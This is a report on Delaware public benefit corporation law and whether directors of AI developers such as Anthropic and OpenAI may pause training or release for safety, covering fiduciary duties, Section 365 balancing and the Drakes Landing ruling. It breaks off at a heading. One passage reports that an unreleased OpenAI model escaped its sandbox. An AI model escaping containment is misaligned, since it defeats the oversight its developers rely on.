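# Delaware public benefit corporation law and directors who halt AI development for safety

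## Directors, stockholders and the public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must weigh alongside its stockholders' financial interests. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, has offered the form since 2013. Anthropic and OpenAI Group, two leading AI developers, are both PBCs, and both slowed their own work in 2026 because they worried about what their systems might do.

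In this report, a pause is a decision to stop or delay the training or release of an AI model for safety reasons, at a cost to stockholders. Directors who pause are spending stockholders' money to protect people who mostly own no stock. Ordinary corporate law gives directors limited freedom to do this openly, and the public benefit corporation (PBC) form gives them more.

### Who decides what

Stockholders put up money for shares in a corporation, which give them a claim on its profits and, usually, votes. They elect the directors but don't run the business themselves. The directors sit together as a board and make the biggest decisions, such as whether to sell the company or whom to appoint as chief executive. The chief executive and the other officers manage the company day to day. One person can hold several of these positions. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, for example, is both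 its chief executive and a member of its board.

The charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware, creates the company when its founders file it with the state. It sets out the classes of stock and the votes each class carries, which need not be equal. To change it, the board must normally propose an amendment and the stockholders must then vote on it.

Because directors control property that belongs to others, Delaware courts hold them to two duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly and deliberate before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the interests of the company and its stockholders ahead of their own. Suppose the board of an AI company votes to shelve a finished model. Voting after ten minutes, without looking at the safety tests, raises a duty of care problem. If a director votes to shelve the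 model because she owns a large stake in a competitor, she has a duty of loyalty problem, however closely she read the tests. The distinction affects directors' personal liability because a Delaware charter can free them from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

### What directors should do and what courts check

Lawyers distinguish a standard of conduct, which describes how directors ought to behave, from a standard of review, which is the test a judge applies if somebody sues. The standard of review is usually more forgiving, because judges know less about the business than the directors did and have hindsight that the directors lacked. Directors who had to pay for every honest mistake would also take very few risks, and stockholders generally want them to take some.

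Courts usually review directors' decisions under the business judgment rule, which presumes that the directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A stockholder who sues must present facts that rebut this presumption, for instance that most of the board stood to gain personally or that the directors were grossly negligent in preparing. A stockholder who cannot do that will almost certainly lose, even if the decision was a bad one. The only remaining claim is waste, which requires a transaction so one-sided that no person of sound business judgment could think the company got adequate value.

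Courts review some board decisions more strictly than others. When a board sells control of the company, a judge may apply enhanced scrutiny and ask whether the directors acted reasonably. When the directors stand on both sides of a deal, they may have to prove that the deal was entirely fair.

Even an ordinary company's board could hold a product back for six months because it feared lawsuits, new regulation or the loss of its customers' trust, and a court would very likely leave the decision alone. The delay would be much harder to defend if the board said that it was for humanity's sake and that stockholders would end up poorer. According to the law firm Cooley, directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may weigh other people's interests only to the extent that doing so advances the financial interests of stockholders.

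How often that limit constrains directors is debatable, since a board can describe most kinds of caution as good business in the long run. It does constrain them when so much money is at stake that this description is no longer believable. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to police the public square, he said, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

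### The public benefit corporation

Section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law requires a PBC's directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. Many other states have laws about directors considering employees, customers or the local community. Cooley notes that those laws tend to permit this rather than require it, whereas a PBC's directors must do the balancing.

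Delaware at first required a supermajority stockholder vote for a company to become a PBC or stop being one. Stockholders who objected could demand appraisal, in which a court would value their shares and the company would have to buy them out in cash. The legislature dropped both rules in 2020, which made the form more attractive to companies with many investors but also easier to leave. PBC status is therefore less permanent than it may sound, unless a company's charter adds some obstacle to leaving.

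Few PBCs are publicly traded. ABC News lists the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, which went public as a conventional corporation in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021.

 

All three companies are much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. No court had written an opinion on what a PBC's directors owe stockholders when control of the company changes hands until July 2026, when a Delaware judge dismissed a suit over a rescue financing at a student lender. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the same outlet that the real test comes if the public benefit "becomes costly". Pausing AI development for safety could well be costly enough to provide that test.

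### Anthropic and OpenAI Group

Anthropic, based in San Francisco, makes the Claude models. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files before selling shares to the public, gives the public benefit in its charter as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly and "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The wording has changed once, according to charter documents that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the state and Willison (2026) quotes. The earliest, from 2021, instead has "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, generally elects a majority of the directors.

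OpenAI started as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2025 it moved its business into a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of the company and appoints and removes its directors. The company kept the nonprofit's purpose. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* reports that this purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity.

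Both purposes are very broad. Neither specifies how fast the company should work or what danger would require it to stop, so the directors must decide both.

### What a pause can look like

A company can stop before or during training. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and that no incident had prompted the delay. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant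 to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds a second reason, early evidence that the company's coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework.

A company can also withhold a finished model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch harmful requests. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

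A slowdown in research is harder to see from outside. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also planned to test a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring at OpenAI added about 20% to computing costs.

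It is unclear whether the pause cost stockholders much. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had merely reached a natural gap between training runs, and Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. Under any company law, directors can easily defend a pause that investors welcome, but they would find it harder to defend a longer one that visibly gave a competitor the lead.

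### What the companies say about pausing alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, once committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. When version 3.0 changed this in February 2026, Anthropic "dropped its pause commitment", in the words of GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but did not lower any safeguard already in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

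Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current in December, explains the change by arguing that total risk depends on every developer. If one stops while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has also made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

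In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that the industry slow down, but the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was giving outside evaluators employee-like access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise interpreted the filing for investors to mean that, apart from giving evaluators this access, Anthropic will slow down only if the industry does. Mowshowitz also thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

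A month after that filing, Anthropic announced a delay that no competitor had agreed to match. This is consistent with the filing, since a company that declines to promise a pause can still choose one. But the directors must make that decision themselves, because the published policy does not settle it. Any stockholder who objects could also cite the company's own statement that a lone pause could leave the world less safe.

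OpenAI has published less on the point. In August 2026 it was rewriting its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company then published a post calling for shared limits across the industry. According to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued in the post that a lab holding back alone can fall behind, and said that its own pause had hurt it competitively.

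### Three separate questions

The standard of conduct determines whether directors may pause AI development, and for a PBC the analysis starts from the balancing duty. Less obviously, directors might sometimes have to pause, or might have to continue.

Directors who balance competing interests badly could still owe no damages. Their liability depends on the standard of review, any protection in the statute or the charter, and the rules on who may sue.

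Votes determine whether directors who pause AI development can be replaced or overruled, and a court may never be involved. A board can lawfully pause a training run, face no liability and still lose its seats to people who restart the run the next morning. In most listed companies, ordinary shareholders could replace the board. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that its structure may make it difficult for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers.

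## What the balancing duty allows and requires

Delaware law states the balancing duty twice. In the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, Section 362(a) defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation intended to produce a public benefit and to operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner". It requires the company's management to balance stockholders' pecuniary interests, the best interests of the people the company materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter. Section 365(a) places the duty on the board, which "shall manage or direct" the business in a way that balances the same interests.

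The words "or direct" matter because officers run large companies from day to day. If a chief executive orders a pause and the directors let it stand, they are still directing the business and still have the balancing duty.

### The three interests

When directors balance interests, the only stockholder interests they weigh are pecuniary, meaning financial. Many Anthropic stockholders presumably also want to survive the arrival of advanced AI, but that wish is not a pecuniary interest. If it counts at all, it is because stockholders are also among the people the company affects.

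That second group is far larger. People can belong to it without working for the company, owning its shares or having a contract with it. A hospital patient would qualify if criminals used the company's model to shut down the hospital's computers. The statute doesn't define "materially", though the word presumably excludes people whom a decision barely affects. If the danger is on the scale that AI developers themselves describe, the group might include everyone.

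A company names its public benefit in its charter, within the limits of Section 362(b), which defines a public benefit as a positive effect, "or reduction of negative effects", on people or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Preventing harm therefore qualifies, which suits a pause in AI development because its main effect is to make harm less likely.

Directors can find reasons both to halt development and to continue it in each of the three interests they must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. A halt may reduce stockholders' returns, but they would also suffer from a disaster that ruined the company. Patients could lose as well as gain from a delay, because the delayed model might have helped researchers find a drug. Anthropic's stated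 benefit covers developing advanced AI as well as doing so responsibly, and OpenAI's presupposes that somebody builds artificial general intelligence.

### A balance without weights

The statute does not rank the interests directors must balance or provide a formula for weighing them. It sets no minimum return for stockholders and has no rule that safety prevails when lives are at stake.

Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, wrote in August that Delaware's courts had not defined what the balance requires. This is still largely right, though it leaves out an opinion from a month earlier on the student lender's rescue financing, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. In it, Cook (2026) reasoned that directors must consider all three interests and inform themselves about each. (He quoted Section 365(a) without the words "or direct", but the omission did not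 affect the case.) He did not explain how to trade one interest against another, and did not need to, because the stockholders' complaint contained nothing about balancing.

It is also unclear whether the board must balance the interests separately in each decision. Section 365(a) describes how the board must run the company, so it could be read as a test of conduct over several years, with decisions that favor stockholders offsetting others that favor the public. But Section 365(b), the safe harbor for directors, applies to "a decision implicating the balance requirement", and the court in Cook applied it to a single financing. A board that is about to pause development would be wise to balance the interests for that decision specifically.

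### Other people's interests in an ordinary corporation

Section 368 does not change the law for ordinary corporations, so their directors may still consider other people's interests only as a means of increasing the company's value to its stockholders. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, has enforced that limit less often than its language might suggest.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion in *In re Trados* (2013) concerned the sale of a software company. Venture capital investors held preferred stock, which entitled them to be paid from the proceeds before the common stockholders, who received nothing. One common stockholder sued. After a trial, the court held that the sale was entirely fair to the common stockholders and that the directors had not breached their duties (Berger, 2013, *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Trados Transaction as Entirely Fair*).

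Later judges, including Cook, have quoted *Trados* on what those duties are. Under that account, stockholders' best interest "must always, within legal limits, be the end", and other groups' interests count only as a means to it. A company may give to charity or pay higher wages because its directors can justify the expense as raising long-run profits. The opinion also lets directors choose the time frame for the company's goals and does not require them to obey stockholders who would prefer something else.

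People usually cite *eBay v. Newmark* against directors with a social mission. The case concerned craigslist, a website that ran most classified ads for free. According to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004, and Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled the rest. After eBay launched a competing site, the two men changed the board elections so that eBay could no longer be sure of a seat. They also issued new stock and adopted a rights plan, or poison pill, which in effect stopped eBay from selling its whole stake to one buyer. They said they were protecting craigslist's culture of public service from whoever might gain control after their deaths.

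In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Chancellor William Chandler left the election change in place but rescinded the stock issuance and the rights plan. Although he admired the two men's wish to serve communities, he refused to let them justify the rights plan by a business policy that "specifically, clearly, and admittedly" did not aim to maximize the company's value for its stockholders.

The ruling is narrower than that sentence sounds. Chandler reviewed the poison pill under enhanced scrutiny, so Newmark and Buckmaster had to prove that they were responding reasonably to a real threat. He wrote that where the business judgment rule applies, the court will not question a rational judgment that helping other people ultimately helps stockholders. He also did not order craigslist to start charging for its free advertisements. A pause in AI development is more like the free advertisements than the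 poison pill, because it is a decision about what to sell and when.

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), Meta stockholder James McRitchie argued that the company's directors should manage it with the whole economy in mind. He pointed out that institutions with diversified holdings owned about three-quarters of Meta's publicly traded stock. If Meta raised its profits by harming the wider economy, those investors could lose more on their other shares than they gained on Meta. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, who had also written the *Trados* opinion, dismissed the suit. He held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company and must try to maximize its long-term value. He took the harm that companies do to outsiders seriously but thought regulation was a much better remedy than corporate law.

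McRitchie's argument would have helped an ordinary AI company's board justify a pause, because a pension fund has little to gain from one developer's lead if a disaster wrecks the rest of its portfolio. After Laster's ruling, the board cannot safely rely on that reasoning.

### Could an ordinary board pause anyway?

Directors could often justify a safety pause on financial grounds, because it could help the company avoid the costs of lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Under the business judgment rule, a court would ask whether it could attribute the pause to any rational business purpose. Avoiding those costs is such a purpose, even if the directors misjudged the risk.

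If releasing a model would break the law, an ordinary board would have to hold it back, even if the fine were smaller than the profit from releasing it. Laster stressed in *McRitchie* that directors cannot loyally pursue profit by knowingly breaking the law.

The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that scholars see the PBC form as nearly redundant because the business judgment rule already protects most ordinary boards that consider people other than stockholders. That seems right for short pauses, such as Anthropic's six-week delay.

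The argument fails when the danger falls mostly on outsiders, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose that a developer is worth $500 billion and that its next model carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe causing $10 trillion of damage. A pause would remove the risk but cost the company $20 billion, mainly by giving away its lead. The expected damage is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, so the pause is well worth it for society as a whole. But even if the courts took everything the company had, its expected loss would be only 1% of $500 billion, so its stockholders would be giving up $20 billion to avoid an expected loss of $5 billion.

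These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the problem does not depend on them, because the possible damage can keep growing while the company's own loss is capped.

Suppose the directors record all this in their minutes, adding that they expect the company never to recover the lost value and that they are pausing to protect the public. In an ordinary corporation, they would lose their best defense, the business judgment rule. Under that rule, courts presume that directors honestly believed they were serving the company's interest, which there means its value to stockholders. The minutes would contradict that presumption. Like Newmark and Buckmaster, the directors would have admitted to a policy of not maximizing the company's value. They could also put their own money at risk. In *McRitchie*, Laster reasoned that directors who knowingly pursued the wrong objective could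 have acted in bad faith, and exculpation does not cover bad faith.

In a PBC, the same minutes are good evidence that the directors did what Section 365(a) requires, because they show that the directors estimated the stockholders' loss, weighed it against the danger to other people and made a decision. PBC directors may permanently lower the company's value for the sake of people outside it, and may admit that they are doing so.

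Directors of a public benefit corporation can admit that they are halting development for humanity's sake, which has some practical value. An ordinary board with the same motive could keep quiet about it, cite reputation instead, and quite possibly avoid liability. But stockholders can seek a company's internal records, and AI developers tend to publish long explanations of why they are slowing down, so the motive could come out. A board that has to present every precaution as profitable also has a reason not to ask its staff what the precaution will cost.

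The difference is larger still when somebody offers to buy the company. Strine (2014), in *Making It Easier for Directors To "Do The Right Thing"*, wrote that an ordinary board selling control must take the highest price and cannot consider which bidder would run the business most responsibly. Cook agreed with him that this duty does not bind a PBC's directors. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) summarizes the ruling as saying that these directors need not seek the highest value to the exclusion of the public benefit and the people affected. If they had paused a training run and a higher bidder planned to restart it, they could therefore weigh that plan against the bid.

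An ordinary corporation might be able to write some of this freedom into its charter. Laster suggested in *McRitchie* that a charter could limit a company to businesses that do not profit at the expense of the wider economy, or could redirect the directors' duties outright. He pointed to the PBC statute as evidence that Delaware's public policy permits the second approach. But he did not need to settle the point to decide the case, so a company that relied on such a charter would take a legal risk that a PBC avoids.

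### Permission to pause and permission to continue

Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that the PBC structure gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". He was right that the board can choose the outcome, but it must do the balancing. Section 365(a) uses the word "shall", and Law360 describes the balancing as an obligation. A board would breach the duty if it released a model without considering whom it might hurt, or paused without considering what the pause would cost stockholders. Cook thought it conceivable that a plaintiff could show bad faith by alleging that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance, although another part of the statute restricts the consequences.

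Once the directors have weighed the three interests, they may choose either to pause or to continue. The board facing a 1% chance of catastrophe could decide to release the model. It might reason that a competitor will release a similar one within weeks, so a pause would hardly reduce the danger, or that the revenue will pay for safety research. Anthropic made a version of the second argument when it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, writing that its safety research depends on building frontier models and that commercial success helps to fund them. A court that deferred to a board's decision to pause would also have to defer to its decision to continue, if the board had taken the same care.

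Directors could still be obliged to pause in unusual circumstances. They would have to stop if the law forbade the next step, or if their charter gave safety priority, as OpenAI's does for some decisions. They could also have to stop if a danger were so likely and so large that no honest weighing could favor going on. But such a danger would probably threaten the stockholders' whole investment too, in which case the board of an ordinary corporation would also have to stop.

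It is harder to think of a case in which the balancing duty would oblige directors to continue development. One possibility follows from Anthropic's published view that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. If directors believed this of the pause they were considering, they could hardly defend it as balancing, because it would hurt stockholders and, by their own account, help nobody else.

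PBC directors also cannot treat their stockholders as donors. A PBC is a for-profit corporation under Section 362(a), and its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests however grave the danger. A nonprofit's directors have no stockholders to consider. OpenAI's board was in that position in 2023, when it fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Israel told TIME he was confident that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, partly because even the directors the Trust elects owe duties to Anthropic's stockholders. A PBC board considering a pause should therefore know roughly what it would cost, and ask whether a shorter delay or a limited release would remove most of the danger for less.

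### Discretion and accountability

Critics object that a duty binds nobody if it lets directors decide either way. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* sets out the scholarly case. The statute gives the people a company affects no right to sue. Stockholders can sue, but courts defer heavily to directors, and stockholders have little reason to challenge a board that favors profit. Scholars therefore doubt that the law can hold directors accountable for sacrificing the interests of everyone but stockholders.

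The reporting rules do not help much. Section 366 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC to give its stockholders, at least every two years, a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. But the board sets the objectives and chooses the standards for measuring progress. The company need not publish the statement or obtain outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it.

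Greg Curtis runs the Holdfast Collective, the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, which is a benefit corporation. He told Latsonas that the form can slip into "greenwashing completely", and that a board with several competing aims can use them to shield its decisions from real scrutiny. On that view, a board could present a commercially convenient delay as a sacrifice for safety.

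In its announcement of the Trust, Anthropic said PBC status gives its board "legal latitude", for instance over whether to deploy an AI system. It acknowledged that the form does not make directors accountable to other stakeholders or align their incentives with the public's interests. Israel told TIME that the company wanted this latitude so that it would not be "railroaded" into launching a model it was not sure was safe.

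There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to directors. Nobody founding an AI company in 2021 could have specified which test result should stop a training run in 2026, and a judge would struggle to decide that afterwards. Giving the public a right to sue might not favor caution, since patients waiting for a treatment could use it to demand faster development. In *McRitchie*, Laster pointed to regulation as the answer if society wants to force companies to limit the harm they do to others. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, similarly told TIME that no form of corporate governance is adequate for AI and that governments must issue binding rules.

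The balancing duty removes a legal obstacle for directors who already want to pause AI development, but gives other directors very little reason to do so. By default, as Anthropic noted, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and all of these powers push a board toward profit. Anthropic created the Trust to change who chooses most of the board.

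## The safe harbor and the first court ruling on it

A stockholder who thinks a PBC's directors gave away too much can sue them, but Section 365(b) makes the suit hard to win. For thirteen years after Delaware created the form in 2013, lawyers advising these directors had little to rely on except the statute and academic articles. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade publicly or plan to soon, but describes the case law on their directors' duties as scarce. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the courts had given no direct guidance. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook gave the first on July 29, 2026, when he decided *Drakes Landing*, the case about the student lender.

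### The text of Section 365(b)

Under the first part of Section 365(b) of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a director owes no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the company's public benefit or is affected by its conduct. The patient in the hacked hospital therefore could not sue an AI developer's directors for balancing competing interests badly. This rule covers only duties that would arise from the company's status as a PBC, so it does not change duties under injury law or contracts.

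The rest of the section is the safe harbor for decisions that involve the balancing duty. A director "will be deemed to satisfy" her fiduciary duties to the stockholders and the corporation if her decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

The statute defines none of these terms. Delaware courts generally call a director disinterested if she has no personal stake in the outcome that stockholders as a whole do not share. Owning the company's stock does not usually create a conflict. "Informed" is vaguer, because the statute does not specify what a director must know or how thoroughly she must investigate. The last condition is very easy to meet because it is worded as a double negative. A decision passes if one sensible person could have approved it, even if most would have voted no.

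The safe harbor's conditions do not require a director to balance the three interests well, or at all. Under a literal reading, a director could learn everything about the people a decision affects, give their interests no weight, and still qualify. A judge might avoid that result by treating a director who never weighed the interests as uninformed, but the text does not require this.

Law360 describes the section as a statutory business judgment rule, and in most cases the section and the rule probably lead to the same result. But courts created the business judgment rule and can replace it with a stricter test, as they do when a board sells control. The legislature created the safe harbor and included no exception for sales of control. The safe harbor also does not mention good faith, which the business judgment rule presumes. Still, Strine's 2014 article read the section as protecting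 a board's "good faith balancing", and a court would probably find a way to deny protection to a director who acted out of spite.

### A student lender runs short of cash

MPower Financing, a Delaware PBC, lends money to international students so they can study in the United States. It had issued more than $600 million in loans by the time of the lawsuit. Cook took the facts from the stockholders' complaint, as a judge must when defendants ask for a dismissal before either side has gathered evidence.

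In late 2024 the company seemed to be heading toward a profit. But its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash on January 31, 2025, and it did not have the money. In October it had hired an investment bank to raise up to $100 million by selling stock at more than $20 a share, but the effort failed.

On January 20, two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, offered $15 million to rescue MPower. The company already owed them nearly $109 million. Together they owned about a quarter of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of its directors. On January 30, the day before the deadline, the funds raised their offer to $20 million and added an option to convert the debt they already held into stock at $2.04 a share. The final conversion price was $2.25, about a seventh of the $15.50 a share at which MPower had last raised money, in July 2021. After conversion,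 the two funds would own nearly 85% of the company, and everyone else's combined stake would fall from 74.5% to 15%.

The board approved the term sheet the next day, with the two Tilden Park directors abstaining, and kept the right to look for a better deal. In February it appointed a special committee of three disinterested directors to decide on the deal. The company's lawyer recommended putting it to a stockholder vote, and the chief executive agreed. One of the Tilden Park directors objected, and also suggested that the committee hire its own lawyers, which it did.

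The committee's financial adviser, Gordian, was instructed to find the same amount of money on terms that diluted the other stockholders much less. Interested parties had nine days, from March 6 to March 15, to study the company's documents and submit an offer. The plaintiffs complained that Gordian never approached likely investors such as Sallie Mae and SoFi, and that it turned away a group of existing stockholders who offered $20 million. In mid-March, owners of more than half the stock wrote to the board to object and ask for a vote.

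The committee approved the deal on March 28 without one. The funds agreed to lend about $28 million. They also gained the right to appoint a majority of the board (seven directors) and to veto mergers, new stock, new debt and the hiring or firing of managers.

Stockholders who owned nearly 30% of the company sued in August 2025. They accused the three committee members of breaching their fiduciary duties and the two funds of aiding and abetting the breach. The court refused their request to expedite the case, and the parties did not argue the motion to dismiss until April 2026.

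### The duty to get the best price

In an ordinary corporation, these directors would have had some reason to worry. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Revlon* (1986) that a board selling control of the company must seek the best price reasonably available for its stockholders. Courts apply enhanced scrutiny to whether the directors did so reasonably, because greed or other personal motives may influence directors and their advisers.

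Nobody disputed that MPower's financing was a change of control, although it took the form of a loan. Under *Revlon*, a judge would have asked whether nine days was long enough to find a better offer and why Gordian rejected the stockholders' proposal. The directors would have had to answer both questions, and they might well have had good answers, given how badly the company needed cash.

Delaware judges have been unclear about whether *Revlon* changes what directors must do or only how closely courts review their conduct. Cook quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's 2001 statement that *Revlon* does not create a new type of fiduciary duty. In 2009 the same court wrote that there is "only one *Revlon* duty", to get the best price. Cook therefore considered both possibilities.

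If *Revlon* is a rule about what directors must do, it cannot bind the directors of a PBC. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance price against the interests of students and the company's public benefit, so they cannot make price their only objective. The plaintiffs came close to admitting this when they accepted that the court might have to modify the rule.

If *Revlon* is a rule about how closely courts review directors' decisions, part of it may still apply to PBCs, because their directors can face the same temptations as other directors when control is for sale. Cook suggested that a court might ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness, which he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny. He did not decide whether Delaware law includes such a test, but he added in a footnote that these plaintiffs' claims would almost certainly have failed under it.

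This test could be far more demanding than the safe harbor, because the judge would have to assess the balance itself and decide how much money a board may give up to protect students, or the public, before the trade becomes unreasonable. Frederick Alexander and colleagues described a more manageable version in a 2014 article that Cook cites. A court could ask whether the board acted reasonably to get the most total value out of the sale, and then defer to the board on how to divide that value between stockholders and the public. Judges have decades of practice with the question about total value.

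Some lawyers call PBC status a "sweet pill", according to Morrison Foerster (2026), because, like a poison pill, it can help a board turn away an unwanted buyer. The firm thinks the ruling supports this view. Directors could refuse the highest bid if it did too little for the other two interests, though the firm expects courts to look closely at how the board handled the sale.

### Why the complaint failed

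Cook did not have to answer these questions because the safe harbor was enough to end the case. He held that the stockholders had to plead facts from which he could reasonably infer that the committee had not met the safe harbor's conditions. Plaintiffs must meet this burden before they can question directors under oath or demand their emails. Cook took the rule from a case about Section 144, a safe harbor for transactions involving conflicts of interest. He did not separately explain why it should apply to PBCs, but it fits the general practice of making plaintiffs plead the facts behind their claims.

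The plaintiffs conceded that all three committee members were disinterested and independent. That left the question of whether they were informed.

Cook noted that Section 144 is much more specific on this point. It lists facts that the approving directors must know, and it requires them to act in good faith and without gross negligence. Section 365(b) has only the word "informed". He turned to the ordinary duty of care, which requires directors to inform themselves of all material information reasonably available to them.

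Cook left open how careless a director can be before she loses the safe harbor, because the plaintiffs lost under both of the tests he might have applied. Under the business judgment rule, she would lose it if she was grossly negligent, which in Delaware corporate law means close to reckless. Under enhanced scrutiny, she would lose it if her efforts to inform herself fell outside the range of reasonableness. One argument for the stricter test here is that Delaware courts normally apply it to changes of control. But it could defeat the purpose of the safe harbor, which Strine and others understood as giving directors the protection of the business judgment rule.

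The plaintiffs had admitted that they could not show gross negligence, so they lost under the business judgment rule. The judge reasoned that PBC directors must consider three interests, so under enhanced scrutiny a plaintiff must allege that the directors did not reasonably inform themselves "as to the three interests". This complaint was only about the search for a better price. Morrison Foerster's lawyers found that it used the words "public benefit" once, to describe MPower's company type. It included no facts about the benefit in MPower's charter, the people the company affected or how the board had balanced the three interests.

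It is not entirely clear what a plaintiff must allege about the three interests. Glover and Korn (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*, read the passage as requiring the plaintiff to allege a failure on all three. On that reading, according to Morrison Foerster, a director could defend herself by showing that she had considered any one of them. A board that studied the public benefit carefully but never asked what its decision would cost stockholders could then still count as informed.

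That result is hard to reconcile with Section 365(a), which requires directors to balance all three interests. A later judge could avoid it by limiting the passage to facts like MPower's, where the committee had looked into the price and the plaintiffs complained that it should have looked harder. The passage would then not cover a board that had ignored the price altogether.

In a later brief, the plaintiffs argued that the committee had not done any balancing. Cook rejected this argument because plaintiffs cannot add allegations to a complaint through a brief and these plaintiffs had no facts to support theirs. He pointed out that they could have demanded the company's records before suing but had not.

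The committee members therefore won without having to show that they had balanced anything. Cooley (2026) notes in its advice to boards that the plaintiffs lost on this issue because they failed to plead it, and that the record did not establish that any balancing took place. The opinion does not show whether the committee ever discussed the students. Critics who think the balancing duty is too weak to hold directors accountable could fairly cite this ruling as an example.

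Cooley also warns that a vague public benefit makes it harder for directors to show whose interests they considered and why. This could be a problem for a company whose stated benefit concerns all of humanity, although a broad purpose also gives its directors more reasons they can cite for a decision.

The last condition was whether any person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved the deal. Cook read this as a question about waste. The phrase "of ordinary, sound judgment" also appears in a definition of waste that the Court of Chancery used in 1993. Courts apply that definition very strictly. For a deal to be waste, the company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever" in return. MPower got money that it urgently needed, so even a terrible price could not make the deal waste.

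The plaintiffs had not pleaded waste or answered the defendants' arguments about it, so Cook adopted this reading without hearing any argument against it. One objection is that the statute refers to a "decision", whereas waste concerns an exchange, and a decision to stop training a model is not obviously an exchange with anyone.

### The claim against the lenders

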